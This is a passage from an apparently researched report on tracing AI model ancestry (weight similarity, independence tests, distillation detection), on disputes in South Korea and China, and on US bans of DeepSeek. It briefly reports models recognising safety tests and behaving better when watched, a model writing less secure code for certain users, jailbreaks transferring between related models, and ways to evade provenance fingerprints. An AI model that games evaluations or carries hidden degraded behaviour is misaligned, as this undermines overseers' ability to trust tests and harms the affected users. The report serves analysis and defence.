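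When two models were highly similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good guide to whether it worked on the other. Results varied among dissimilar pairs, some of which also shared weaknesses. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights. A buyer can therefore treat similarity as a warning of shared weaknesses, but can't assume that two products with different ancestors will fail on different attacks.

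Angell and colleagues measured similarity between models directly, without tracing their lineage, so their main result is only indirectly about ancestry. Their distillation experiments are more relevant. They trained a Qwen model on a Llama model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, a Llama model on Qwen's answers, and another Qwen model on Gemma's. Similarity between student and teacher rose in all three pairs, from 0.28 to 0.42 in the last. After this training, jailbreaks that worked on the student also worked on the teacher more often, although the training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

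The experiment shows that training on another model's ordinary text can make two unrelated models more alike in a way that matters for security, whereas in the experiments with numbers, preferences mostly failed to pass between families. The experiment measured attacks from student to teacher, so it doesn't directly show how many of the teacher's weaknesses the student acquired. Distillation also creates a risk for the teacher's developer, since anyone who distils a closed model gets a copy on which to prepare attacks.

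Related models may share ordinary mistakes as well. Suppose a company uses one model to write code and another to check it, and each misses 10% of security flaws. If their misses are independent, 1% of flaws get past both, but if they miss the same flaws, 10% do, and the second model adds nothing. Two products with different brand names could miss nearly the same flaws if both are fine-tuned from the same base model.

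Shared jailbreaks make it plausible that related models tend to get the same problems wrong, but they don't prove it, because two related models may represent text similarly and still have learned different facts in fine-tuning. A buyer can check without knowing either model's ancestry by running both on problems with known answers, measuring how often both are wrong, and comparing that rate with the product of their separate error rates. Ancestry helps the buyer decide which pairs to check first.

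### Separating ancestry from everything else

R1-0528 and GPT-5 differ in developer, country, size, release date, safety training, the mix of languages in their data, and who can download them. A difference in their behaviour could come from any of these. Comparisons that hold something fixed are more informative, such as R1 and V3, which have the same base, or the Qwen and Llama distillations, which used the same training text.

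Comparing models from one country removes nationality as an explanation for their differences. In July 2025, CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, published safety ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, one model was rated "controllable risk", three were low risk and nine were medium risk. CAICT's categories aren't comparable with CAISI's, but its ratings vary in a way that a single label for Chinese models would hide.

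Tests are becoming less dependable because models increasingly recognise them and may then behave better than they would in use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Comparing an older model that doesn't recognise tests with a newer one that does could unfairly favour the newer one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in Chinese models, but this could happen with any model that can recognise a test.

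An observed difference also doesn't show whether the developer intended it. DeepSeek probably trained R1 on purpose to give approved answers about Taiwan, since Chinese rules require AI services to follow official content standards. The insecure code is harder to explain as deliberate. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to produce it, and suggests emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour changes its behaviour elsewhere. R1 may have learned to associate the word "Uyghurs" with something bad, and then done worse work for Uyghur customers. Limited security training would be enough to explain R1-0528's weakness to hijacking, without any political motive.

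The cause of the insecure code makes no difference to a company whose website has a security hole, but it matters for deciding what else to look for. If it is an accident, tests with a wide range of customers and subjects should reveal most cases. If somebody planted it, they would have had good reason to choose a trigger less obvious than the word "Tibet".

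## Tests that try to establish a model's ancestry

The studies of insecure code and censorship relied on DeepSeek's own account of which models it had started from. A supplier that wants to hide a model's ancestry may give a false account or none, and a buyer or regulator then has to work it out from the model itself.

A test's chance of success depends mainly on what the parent model contributed. If a developer started from another model's weights, the new model's weights usually contain strong evidence of this, even after much further training. If the developer only trained on another model's text, the weights contain no direct evidence, and an investigator has to look for traces in how the new model writes.

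### Measuring how similar two sets of weights are

The simplest test takes the same group of weights from each model, as two lists a and b, and computes their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The cosine similarity of two models' lists of weights is 1 if the lists are proportional. It is close to 0 if the lists are unrelated and their values scatter around zero, as most of a language model's weights do. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a score of 0.998 between a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B and the original, and 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

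Some groups of weights are nearly all positive, however, and any two lists of positive numbers of similar size point in roughly the same direction. Suppose a = (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) and b = (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9). The variations in the two lists are unrelated, but a · b is 4.00 and each list has a squared length of 4.04, so the cosine similarity is 0.99. Subtracting each list's average first gives the Pearson correlation, which is 0 here. Mistaking this kind of similarity for evidence of shared ancestry led to a public accusation in South Korea, described below.

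Another method, from *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), reduces each layer to a single number, the standard deviation of the weights in one type of attention matrix (part of the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones). These numbers form a curve from the model's first layer to its last, and the test correlates the curves of two models. The models can differ in size, because a shorter curve can be stretched to match a longer one. But each curve has only a few dozen points, and unrelated models often have similar curves. Among the twelve models compared in the paper, most pairs correlated at 0.3 to 0.7, so a correlation of 0.6 is not evidence of descent.

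*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tests three earlier methods, including this one, on more than 110 pairs of open models. All three gave high scores to models fine-tuned from the same base. They were much worse at telling independent models from models in the same series but of different sizes, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The paper's own measure, which uses the square root of the sum of squared weights in each matrix, separates those groups better. When weights average about zero, this is the standard deviation times a constant, so the improvement may come from including more types of matrix. Two models in a series need not share any weights, so a measure that links them detects how a developer trains models rather than descent.

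Bin Adil and Aamir combined four kinds of weight comparison in a free tool that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-weight model instead of all 15 gigabytes. They tested it on 13 models whose parents the organisations involved had documented, and it identified the right parent out of eight candidates every time. It also produced no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs, but with a sample that size the true rate could still be almost 3%. The tool compares each model with 37 possible ancestors, so even a 1% rate would produce a false parent in about three in ten scans of unrelated models, if the errors were independent.

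The tool can also estimate the recipe of a merge. It looks for fractions αᵢ that add up to 1 and make

merged weights ≈ α₁ × (parent 1) + α₂ × (parent 2) + …

as accurate as possible. The maker of Monarch-7B had published fractions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, the user has to supply the list of possible parents. In one test, the list included a model's grandparents but not its parent, and the tool gave a grandparent a fraction of 0.44.

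### Testing whether two models are independent

A similarity score between two models means little unless we know how similar unrelated models are. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a test that gives a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as much similarity as was observed if the two models had started from separate random weights.

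The test uses the fact that the order of a model's hidden units is arbitrary. Each layer has thousands of these units, and shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's output. A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order. In two independent models, unit 412 of one has no reason to resemble unit 412 of the other more than any other unit. The researchers therefore shuffle one model's units T times and count the shuffled copies, k, that are at least as similar to the other model as the unshuffled version is. Apart from a rule for breaking ties,

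p = (1 + k) / (T + 1).

With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01. A faster version of the test matches each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks whether the matched units are in the same positions.

Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. The faster version gave a p-value of practically zero for all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been derived from Llama 2 and trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, is related to Meta's Llama 2 70B. When they trained two models on the same data starting from different random weights, the test correctly classified them as independent.

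Anyone can defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which doesn't reduce the model's performance. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that matches units by two different kinds of internal activity and checks whether both give the same matches. Its results aren't guaranteed to be exact p-values, but they looked like valid p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs. On related pairs they were almost zero, even after the researchers replaced a layer's main block and trained the replacement from scratch. The test also works across architectures. It identified which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1-8B in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

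Other fingerprints taken from inside a model are also hard to remove by accident. The fingerprint in *SELF* (2025) stayed close to Llama 2's even after fine-tuning had badly damaged the model. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing a request. This fingerprint survives quantisation, fine-tuning and merging, but it is vulnerable to attacks that remove the model's refusals, and many people who modify open models want to remove those anyway.

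Deliberate evasion is harder to rule out. Bin Adil and Aamir note that published attacks have defeated fingerprints previously thought robust. Their own tool found no match for a model whose makers had expanded a 32-layer parent to 48 layers, even though the makers weren't trying to hide its ancestry.

None of these tests can identify a distilled model's teacher. Zhu and colleagues define a distilled model as independent of its teacher if the two started from different random weights.

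### Testing a model through its interface

A company that rents a model can't inspect its weights, but it can compare the model's answers with those of a suspected parent. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged, so a parent and child often continue the same prompt in the same way. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models' outputs match and compares that rate with the rate for unrelated control models. According to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), a more elaborate test of this kind is competitive with methods that inspect the model's internals.

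These tests work best when the provider isn't trying to evade them. *Stemma* (2026), for example, needs only the suspect model's text and the suspected parent's scores for each possible next token. It assumes the provider may know the general method but not the prompts.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test based on the order of the parent's training data. Models tend to retain the most from the data they were trained on last. If the parent's developer shuffled the data at random, a descendant should tend to predict the later documents better than the earlier ones, while an unrelated model should show no such pattern. Across more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. The test requires the exact order of the training data, so a regulator could run it on most commercial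 models only with the parent developer's help.

### Identifying a teacher

For distillation, investigators look for signs that a model has become more like a particular teacher. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect model with an earlier checkpoint of the same model. For a text y written by a possible teacher, the score is

score = ℓ(y, earlier checkpoint) − ℓ(y, suspect),

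where ℓ is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens in the text. The score is high if the suspect finds the teacher's text much more predictable than the earlier checkpoint did. The comparison matters because some text is easy for any model to predict.

Rawat and colleagues distilled 19 small models, and the method identified the right teacher for each from four candidates. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven released models known to have learned from it. But the method stopped working when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning. This is a serious limitation because developers of closed models often hide the reasoning or show only a summary.

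Deciding whether any of the candidates was a model's teacher is harder than choosing the most likely candidate. Rawat and colleagues set a threshold that gave the right answer in 85.5% of cases with their own models but 53.6% with released models, where guessing would give 50%. Thresholds fitted to similar released models were right in 92.9% of cases. In another test, they set the threshold without using any students of a particular teacher, then removed that teacher from the candidates. The method named a wrong teacher for 5 of the 19 students.

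In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs no earlier checkpoint. They replace each word in a model's answers with its part of speech and count short sequences such as "determiner, adjective, noun". They then check whether the suspect's patterns are unusually close to one candidate's, allowing for how close the candidates are to each other. They tested this on 12 public models that other developers had made by further training two of DeepSeek's R1 distillations. The method chose R1 from ten candidates for all 12, whether the prompts were mathematical or conversational. Rawat and colleagues' method identified only 3 of the 12 on mathematical prompts when it had to use an already distilled checkpoint for comparison.

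This is better evidence than one might expect from grammar alone, but all 12 models had the same teacher and came from the same two parents. The method also had to choose one of ten candidates for each model. In a separate experiment where it could decline to choose, it named no teacher for any of the 38 students whose real teacher was missing from the list. Accuracy fell sharply when Jang and colleagues added close relatives of the teacher to the candidates. They also found that more fine-tuning can make an earlier teacher impossible to identify, so a negative result doesn't show that a developer never used that teacher.

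A match may also have an indirect explanation. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B had moved closer to DeepSeek-R1's text than to any other candidate's. Alibaba released QwQ-32B two months after R1, so it could have trained the model on R1's answers. It could also have used a third model's answers that resembled R1's. The researchers describe this result as preliminary.

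Synthetic data mixed into a much larger training set leaves the least evidence. The students in these experiments learned from a teacher's answers in a dedicated stage of fine-tuning. The main experiments don't cover a base model trained on some of a teacher's text among trillions of tokens of web pages, or training on text that another model had reworded. Regulators have to rely mostly on the developer's records to trace that kind of ancestry.

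### Fingerprints and watermarks planted by a developer

Before releasing a model, a developer can make it easier to trace by training it to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. This kind of fingerprint is a harmless backdoor, and further training can remove it, as it can other backdoors. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning completely erased one earlier fingerprint and that merging quickly erased two. *KinGuard* plants knowledge of a subject instead of a fixed phrase, and its fingerprint still worked nearly 100% of the time after merging with a mathematics model. *CTCC* (2025) spreads its trigger over several turns of a conversation and also reports better resistance to merging than older methods.

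A developer can also watermark the text a model writes by making it slightly favour certain words in a pattern that only someone with a key can detect. A student model trained on enough of that text may pick up the pattern, which would be direct evidence that it was trained on synthetic data. But according to Rawat and colleagues, later training can often weaken or remove the pattern.

The parent model's developer has to plant a fingerprint or watermark before anyone copies the model or collects its text, and then either reveal the secret needed to detect it or run the test itself. These methods can't help with models already in circulation without them.

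### Cisco's definition of derivation

Investigators also need to agree on what counts as related. Cisco published its Model Provenance Constitution because two reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether two models are related. It counts two models as related if one is an exact copy of the other, started training from the other's weights, was distilled from it, or came from it by a mechanical change such as quantisation or merging. Any chain of these steps also counts.

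Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence: official documentation that names the parent and the method, a check of the weights, and third-party analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. If the evidence is ambiguous, Cisco treats the models as independent, because a false match can immediately lead to an accusation of theft or a licence dispute, while other checks may catch a missed match. That makes sense for licensing. A security team might prefer the opposite default, since overlooking a known weakness is usually worse than testing one extra model for it.

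Cisco's definition of model ancestry explicitly includes distillation, but it describes every relationship it covers as derivation of weights. That description doesn't fit distillation, because a student model need not receive any weights from its teacher. Cisco's tool for tracing models compares weights, so it can't confirm that one model was distilled from another. Evidence of distillation will usually have to come from documentation.

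The definition also leaves out some connections that matter for risk. Two models count as independent even if they picked up the same backdoor from poisoned web pages. Two models trained separately from the same random starting weights also count as independent, although a shared start made it easier for preferences to pass between Tang and colleagues' Pythia models.

Cisco's definition gives a yes-or-no answer to whether one model descends from another, however many steps separate them. A model with 1% of another's weights mixed in counts as a descendant, just as a full copy does. South Korea's government had to decide what to do about a mostly domestic model with a foreign part.

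### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT is running a contest to develop national foundation models and supplies the teams with computing power and data. Five teams entered the first round. SemiAnalysis reports that benchmarks counted for 40% of the score, expert review for 35% and user tests for 25%. The ministry planned to eliminate one team per round until two were left at the end of 2026.

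According to Digital Today, the ministry's guidance required a domestic model whose developer had done everything from design to pre-training, and excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models. People in the industry called this building a model "from scratch", but weeks before the first decision they found they disagreed about what the term meant.

The first dispute involved Solar Open 100B, a model from the Korean company Upstage. Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of another Korean company, Sionic AI, suggested that Upstage had fine-tuned it from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. KoreaTechDesk reports that Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale a model's activations between steps. Cosine similarity is misleading for these weights because they typically start at 1 and stay mostly positive. Upstage's chief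 executive, Kim Sung-hoon, responded with a public verification meeting in Seoul.

Ko's company, Sionic AI, then revised its analysis. *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* adds two comparisons missing from the accusation, one with a model known to descend from GLM-4.5-Air and one with an unrelated Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-MoE.

| Models compared | Known relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
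| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tune of GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Solar Open and Phi-3.5-MoE | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By the original measure, Solar Open was more similar to Microsoft's model than to GLM, the model Upstage had supposedly copied. Matching layers of Solar Open and GLM were also only slightly more similar (0.950 on average) than different layers (0.940). If Upstage had fine-tuned GLM, the matching layers should have been clearly more alike.

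Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm weights can't settle the question. They make up less than 0.0002% of the model, and Yoon and colleagues avoid them because they are easy to alter. Still, the new figures are fairly good evidence against ordinary fine-tuning, because INTELLECT-3's correlation with its parent stayed near 1 even after training changed up to 96% of the LayerNorm weights in its early layers. Comparing weights can't reveal whether Upstage trained on text written by a foreign model.

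The second dispute, over Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, was easier to resolve. The model uses a vision encoder, a separate network that turns images into a form the language model can process. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports that the encoder's weights had a cosine similarity of 99.51% with those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen, and that Naver admitted using Alibaba's encoder. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* also reports a high Pearson correlation. Naver told the newspaper that the encoder was "a kind of tool" and that the company could switch to its own later.

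On January 15, 2026, the ministry eliminated Naver. It also eliminated NC AI, which had the lowest score, as planned, while LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced. In a briefing published in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team had to start from initialised weights and train them itself. Using outside encoders was common, but Naver had used another developer's video and audio encoders with their weights frozen. Ryu's evidence was Naver's own technical report, where the company openly disclosed this. The similarity score had drawn attention to the encoder, but the ministry could have made the same decision by reading the documentation.

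The ministry found that the other teams had designed and trained their models themselves. It treated complaints about how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited their references as an ethical shortcoming, not a technical failure. A team building "from scratch" could therefore borrow published code and designs, but not finished weights.

Ryu emphasized the frozen weights so much that it is unclear whether Naver would have passed if it had trained the Qwen encoder a little further. The encoder would still have started from Alibaba's weights, and a backdoor in them might have survived. Ryu also didn't say whether a team could train on text from foreign models. The ministry promised more specific criteria, with scores that depend on how much of the training a team did itself. In June 2026, *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) announced Naver's own vision encoder.

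### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

An earlier dispute in China had no independent party to judge it. In July 2025, Yoon and colleagues, under the name Honest AGI Community, accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative blocks in each layer and uses only some of them for each token. Yoon and colleagues alleged that Huawei had made these blocks by copying and modifying parts of Qwen, then trained the model further.

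The evidence was an average correlation of 0.927 between the two models' standard-deviation curves across four types of attention matrix. Huawei denied the accusation. According to The Decoder, the company said it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend hardware. Huawei did acknowledge using open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The accusers' analysis then disappeared from GitHub.

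A correlation of 0.927 is well above the 0.3 to 0.7 range of most pairs, and the two models' feed-forward layers also had similar curves. These results are harder to dismiss than the original figure for Solar Open. But Yoon and colleagues also found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which includes models of different sizes that don't normally start from each other's weights. The gap between 0.9 and 0.927 is too small to prove copying, especially since Chen and colleagues found that this kind of score often fails to separate models in the same series from unrelated ones.

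A better test is possible because Huawei published Pangu's weights, and Zhu and colleagues designed their second test for models with different architectures. The result wouldn't matter under a rule based on the developer's country, because Pangu's and Qwen's developers are both Chinese. But a company that uses Pangu could use the result to decide whether to check the model for weaknesses found in Qwen.

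## Rules that bar or admit models by origin

South Korea's ministry had to decide how much foreign ancestry a national model could have. Most US rules against Chinese AI set no such limit. They bar anything made by a particular developer, usually DeepSeek. These rules are easy to apply to DeepSeek's own app, but much harder to apply to a model that an American company built from DeepSeek's weights or trained on text generated by DeepSeek's models.

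### Two bans in one defence act

In December 2025, Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, its annual defence policy law. The act contains two bans on DeepSeek that cover different things.

In Section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 (reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws), Congress gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to have "covered artificial intelligence" removed from the Department of Defense's systems and devices. It also barred contractors from using such AI to perform contracts with the department. The term means "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". It also includes AI developed by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, or by any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake.

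This definition covers weights as well as apps. A contractor that runs R1 on a computer with no internet connection is still using AI that DeepSeek developed. The definition also covers DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, because DeepSeek made that model by further training Meta's weights.

An American fine-tune of a DeepSeek model, such as Perplexity's R1 1776, is a harder case. Perplexity could argue that it, not DeepSeek, developed R1 1776. The word "successor" doesn't obviously defeat that argument, because "developed by" seems to apply to the successor too. On that reading, Congress added the word to cover DeepSeek's own later models, such as V4.

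A Pentagon lawyer could argue that R1 1776 still contains AI that DeepSeek developed, since fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. The argument is stronger for a product that adds an adapter to R1, because the adapter leaves all of DeepSeek's original weights unchanged. Section 1532 doesn't define "developed" or "successor", so the ban may or may not cover these models, and a cautious contractor would treat any fine-tune of a DeepSeek model as banned. It would be much harder to argue that the ban covers an American company's Llama model trained on R1's answers, because that model contains none of DeepSeek's weights.

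The contractor ban covers only work on the department's contracts, so a defence company can still use DeepSeek for its other customers. The Secretary can waive either ban case by case for research, evaluation and testing that national security requires, intelligence and other military operations, or mission-critical functions. Without the waiver for testing, the department could not look for backdoors in DeepSeek's models on its own machines.

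Section 6604, which covers the intelligence agencies, is much narrower. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, the Director of National Intelligence had 60 days to write standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from the agencies' national security systems, including those run by contractors. The standards must include exceptions for national security purposes and research.

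A file of weights is not obviously an application or a service, so an intelligence agency that ran R1 on its own servers, using another developer's software, could reasonably conclude that section 6604 didn't apply. Congress used the broader term "artificial intelligence" in section 1532 of the same law, and courts usually assume that different words in a law have different meanings. But some intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, belong to the Department of Defense, so section 1532 applies to them anyway.

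### The Homeland Security order

A separate ban, Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, requires federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes it in detail. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order with a release date of July 24, 2026, but the department did not publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, until October 20. Chen (2026), in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, noted that the news came a couple of days after DeepSeek released its latest model. That release can't have prompted the order, given the July date.

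The order requires agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove their products. It doesn't apply to national security systems or to systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence. It also doesn't restrict private businesses or individuals (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

Its legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the act to a 2017 Homeland Security directive against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Congress set up a council of several agencies to investigate suppliers and recommend excluding them from new purchases, removing their existing products, or both. The Director of National Intelligence then decides for intelligence systems, the Secretary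 of Homeland Security for civilian agencies and the Secretary of Defense for defence systems.

Officials can use the act against a supplier from any country. The first order under it, in 2025, excluded the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis from intelligence work. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, a federal appeals court relied on a broad reading of the act when it upheld the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic, an American AI developer, from its supply chain. The act is therefore better described as a power to exclude suppliers officials consider risky than as a nationality rule, although nationality can be one of the reasons for exclusion.

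The DeepSeek order covers more than the Acronis order. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) describes the Acronis order as covering the company, its parent, its affiliates and subordinate organisations, and all Acronis products and services. The DeepSeek order adds "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

Bot Mutiny quotes no definition of "implementations", and AI developers have no settled meaning for the word. It could cover only products that run a DeepSeek model, such as a customer-service chatbot built on R1. It could also cover any model fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights or trained on text that a DeepSeek model wrote. Taken literally, the phrase could even include an accounting program that contains no AI but whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code.

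Homeland Security probably didn't intend the last of these, since agencies would have no practical way to find such programs. But "developed using" describes the accounting program at least as well as it describes the chatbot, which uses DeepSeek when it runs. In *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, Udinmwen (2026) calls third-party implementations a major tracking challenge, which they would be even under the narrower readings.

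In Bot Mutiny's summary, the instruction to remove products includes third-party products, but the instruction to stop buying products does not. An agency that followed the summary literally could buy a fine-tune of R1 but would then have to remove it immediately, so few agencies would buy one in practice.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can grant an exception if an agency asks within 60 days of the order's issuance, gives a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function, and describes any other ways of reducing the risk. Counted from July 24, that period ended on September 22, four weeks before publication, and the published notice includes no explanation of how to count it. Agencies may well have received the order in July, but suppliers that first read it in October may have been too late to persuade their customers to apply.

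### Which of the order's reasons apply to weights

Most of the risks that Homeland Security lists come from DeepSeek's servers and app. The servers are in China, where, according to the order, the law gives the government's cyber and intelligence services extensive authority to access private companies' infrastructure. Users who create an account on a DeepSeek-hosted service give the company personal information and may let it track them. They may also send sensitive data to China in the prompts they type into DeepSeek's applications. The order also cites research that found several critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

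None of these risks arises when an agency runs R1 on its own hardware or when an American company hosts it. Only one of the sentences Bot Mutiny quotes is about the model: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." That sentence is the only quoted justification for the ban on locally run weights and for most of the ban on third-party products.

Ordinary malware would more likely be in the code distributed with a model than in its weights. The claim about other vulnerabilities has better support, because CAISI had found R1-0528 much easier to hijack than the American models it tested. Homeland Security could also have argued that an intelligence service with access to DeepSeek's systems might alter a model before its release. That would be a reason to distrust the weights wherever they run, but the quoted passages are about access to data.

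The interim measures also concern data. Until agencies have removed DeepSeek's products, the order encourages them to monitor network traffic, log and control outgoing data, and flag unusual activity. These are sensible precautions against an app that sends prompts to China, but they would do little about a chatbot that writes insecure code for certain customers. An agency could find that problem only by testing the chatbot or its code.

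The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" also does not distinguish a fine-tune of R1 from a Llama model trained on text generated by R1, although the fine-tune is much more likely to inherit a backdoor.

### What contractors have to find out

A contract clause, numbered 52.204-30 in the federal procurement rules, requires contractors to comply with orders under the 2018 act. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that a contractor may not supply a banned product or use one in performing the contract. It must also check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders at least once every three months while the contract lasts. A contractor that discovers a banned product must report it within three business days and give further details within another ten.

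Before signing, the contractor has to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it would be supplying or using anything banned. The clause defines this as a search for information the contractor already has, and expressly doesn't require an audit. A contractor that bought a chatbot without learning what model it runs on could therefore make a reasonable inquiry and find nothing. It would not have to compare weights or test for a teacher model.

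It is also unclear what counts as "use". After the Acronis order, the National Law Review wrote that contractors could only speculate about what counted as prohibited use until the officials responsible for the procurement rules addressed it. Contractors can at least recognise backup software like Acronis's by name, but they may not know that a document-search tool relies on a quantised copy of a DeepSeek model, especially if the tool's supplier got the copy from an unaffiliated user on Hugging Face.

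An older rule deals with components more clearly. The Pentagon's ban on telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE applies when the equipment is used "as a substantial or essential component of any system, or as critical technology". The wording appears in the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a memo that revises the Pentagon's procurement rules. Bidders must declare whether they use such equipment, and officials may generally rely on a "does not" unless they have an independent reason to doubt it.

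The same test would give fairly sensible results for AI. The base weights of a fine-tune are clearly an essential component, while a few DeepSeek answers among trillions of tokens of web text are not. Some cases would still be difficult, such as a model that gets most of its reasoning ability from R1's text. Neither Section 1532 nor the third-party phrase in the Homeland Security order has such a threshold. A declaration would also make the supplier responsible for knowing the ancestry, which is more realistic than expecting the buyer to work it out, though a supplier could still lie.

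### Extending the Pentagon ban to other Chinese developers

Americans use models from other Chinese companies besides DeepSeek. Section 1532 requires the Secretary of Defense to consider issuing guidance against models from a wider group, "covered artificial intelligence companies", if the Secretary finds that those models pose a national security risk. If the Secretary issues the guidance, contractors may not use the models on defence work either. The Secretary need not issue it, so section 1532 does not automatically ban Qwen and Kimi, whose developers belong to the group.

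A developer belongs to the group if it is on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US trade blacklists, or on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list. It also belongs if it is domiciled in a "covered nation" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), or if it is based elsewhere but owned, controlled or influenced by one of those countries, without adequate safeguards.

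Politics affects which companies appear on the lists. On February 13, 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba, the search company Baidu and others to the 1260H list, then withdrew the additions minutes later without explanation, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026). In June it published a new list in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), and this time Alibaba stayed on it.

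The same month, a Reuters report carried by Aaj News, *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026), said that in 2025 an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, one of the trade blacklists. The Trump administration held off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, so a contractor can't assume that a developer missing from the list has passed a security review. The delay didn't affect DeepSeek's status under section 1532, because Congress had banned its AI by name.

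Alibaba sued in a federal court in California over its listing as a Chinese military company. On July 5, 2026, the court gave it limited temporary relief. According to the Assistant Secretary's memo, the order suspends a rule that stops the Pentagon from contracting with companies whose lobbyists also work for Chinese military companies. Officials must treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for all other purposes, so the order doesn't affect its position under section 1532.

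Even if Alibaba wins, it may still count as a covered company because of where it is domiciled. It's unclear whether it would, because section 1532 doesn't define "domiciled", and Alibaba has its headquarters in Hangzhou but its parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. The Pentagon can use the 1260H list to cover Alibaba without settling where it is domiciled.

The memo also contains a rule on Chinese military companies. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon may not award contracts to companies on the 1260H list that operate in the United States, or to companies they control. This rule does have an exception for components. If a court treated weights as a component, an American company could sell the Pentagon a product built on Qwen without breaking this particular rule, although Alibaba couldn't sell it directly.

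### The preference for American models

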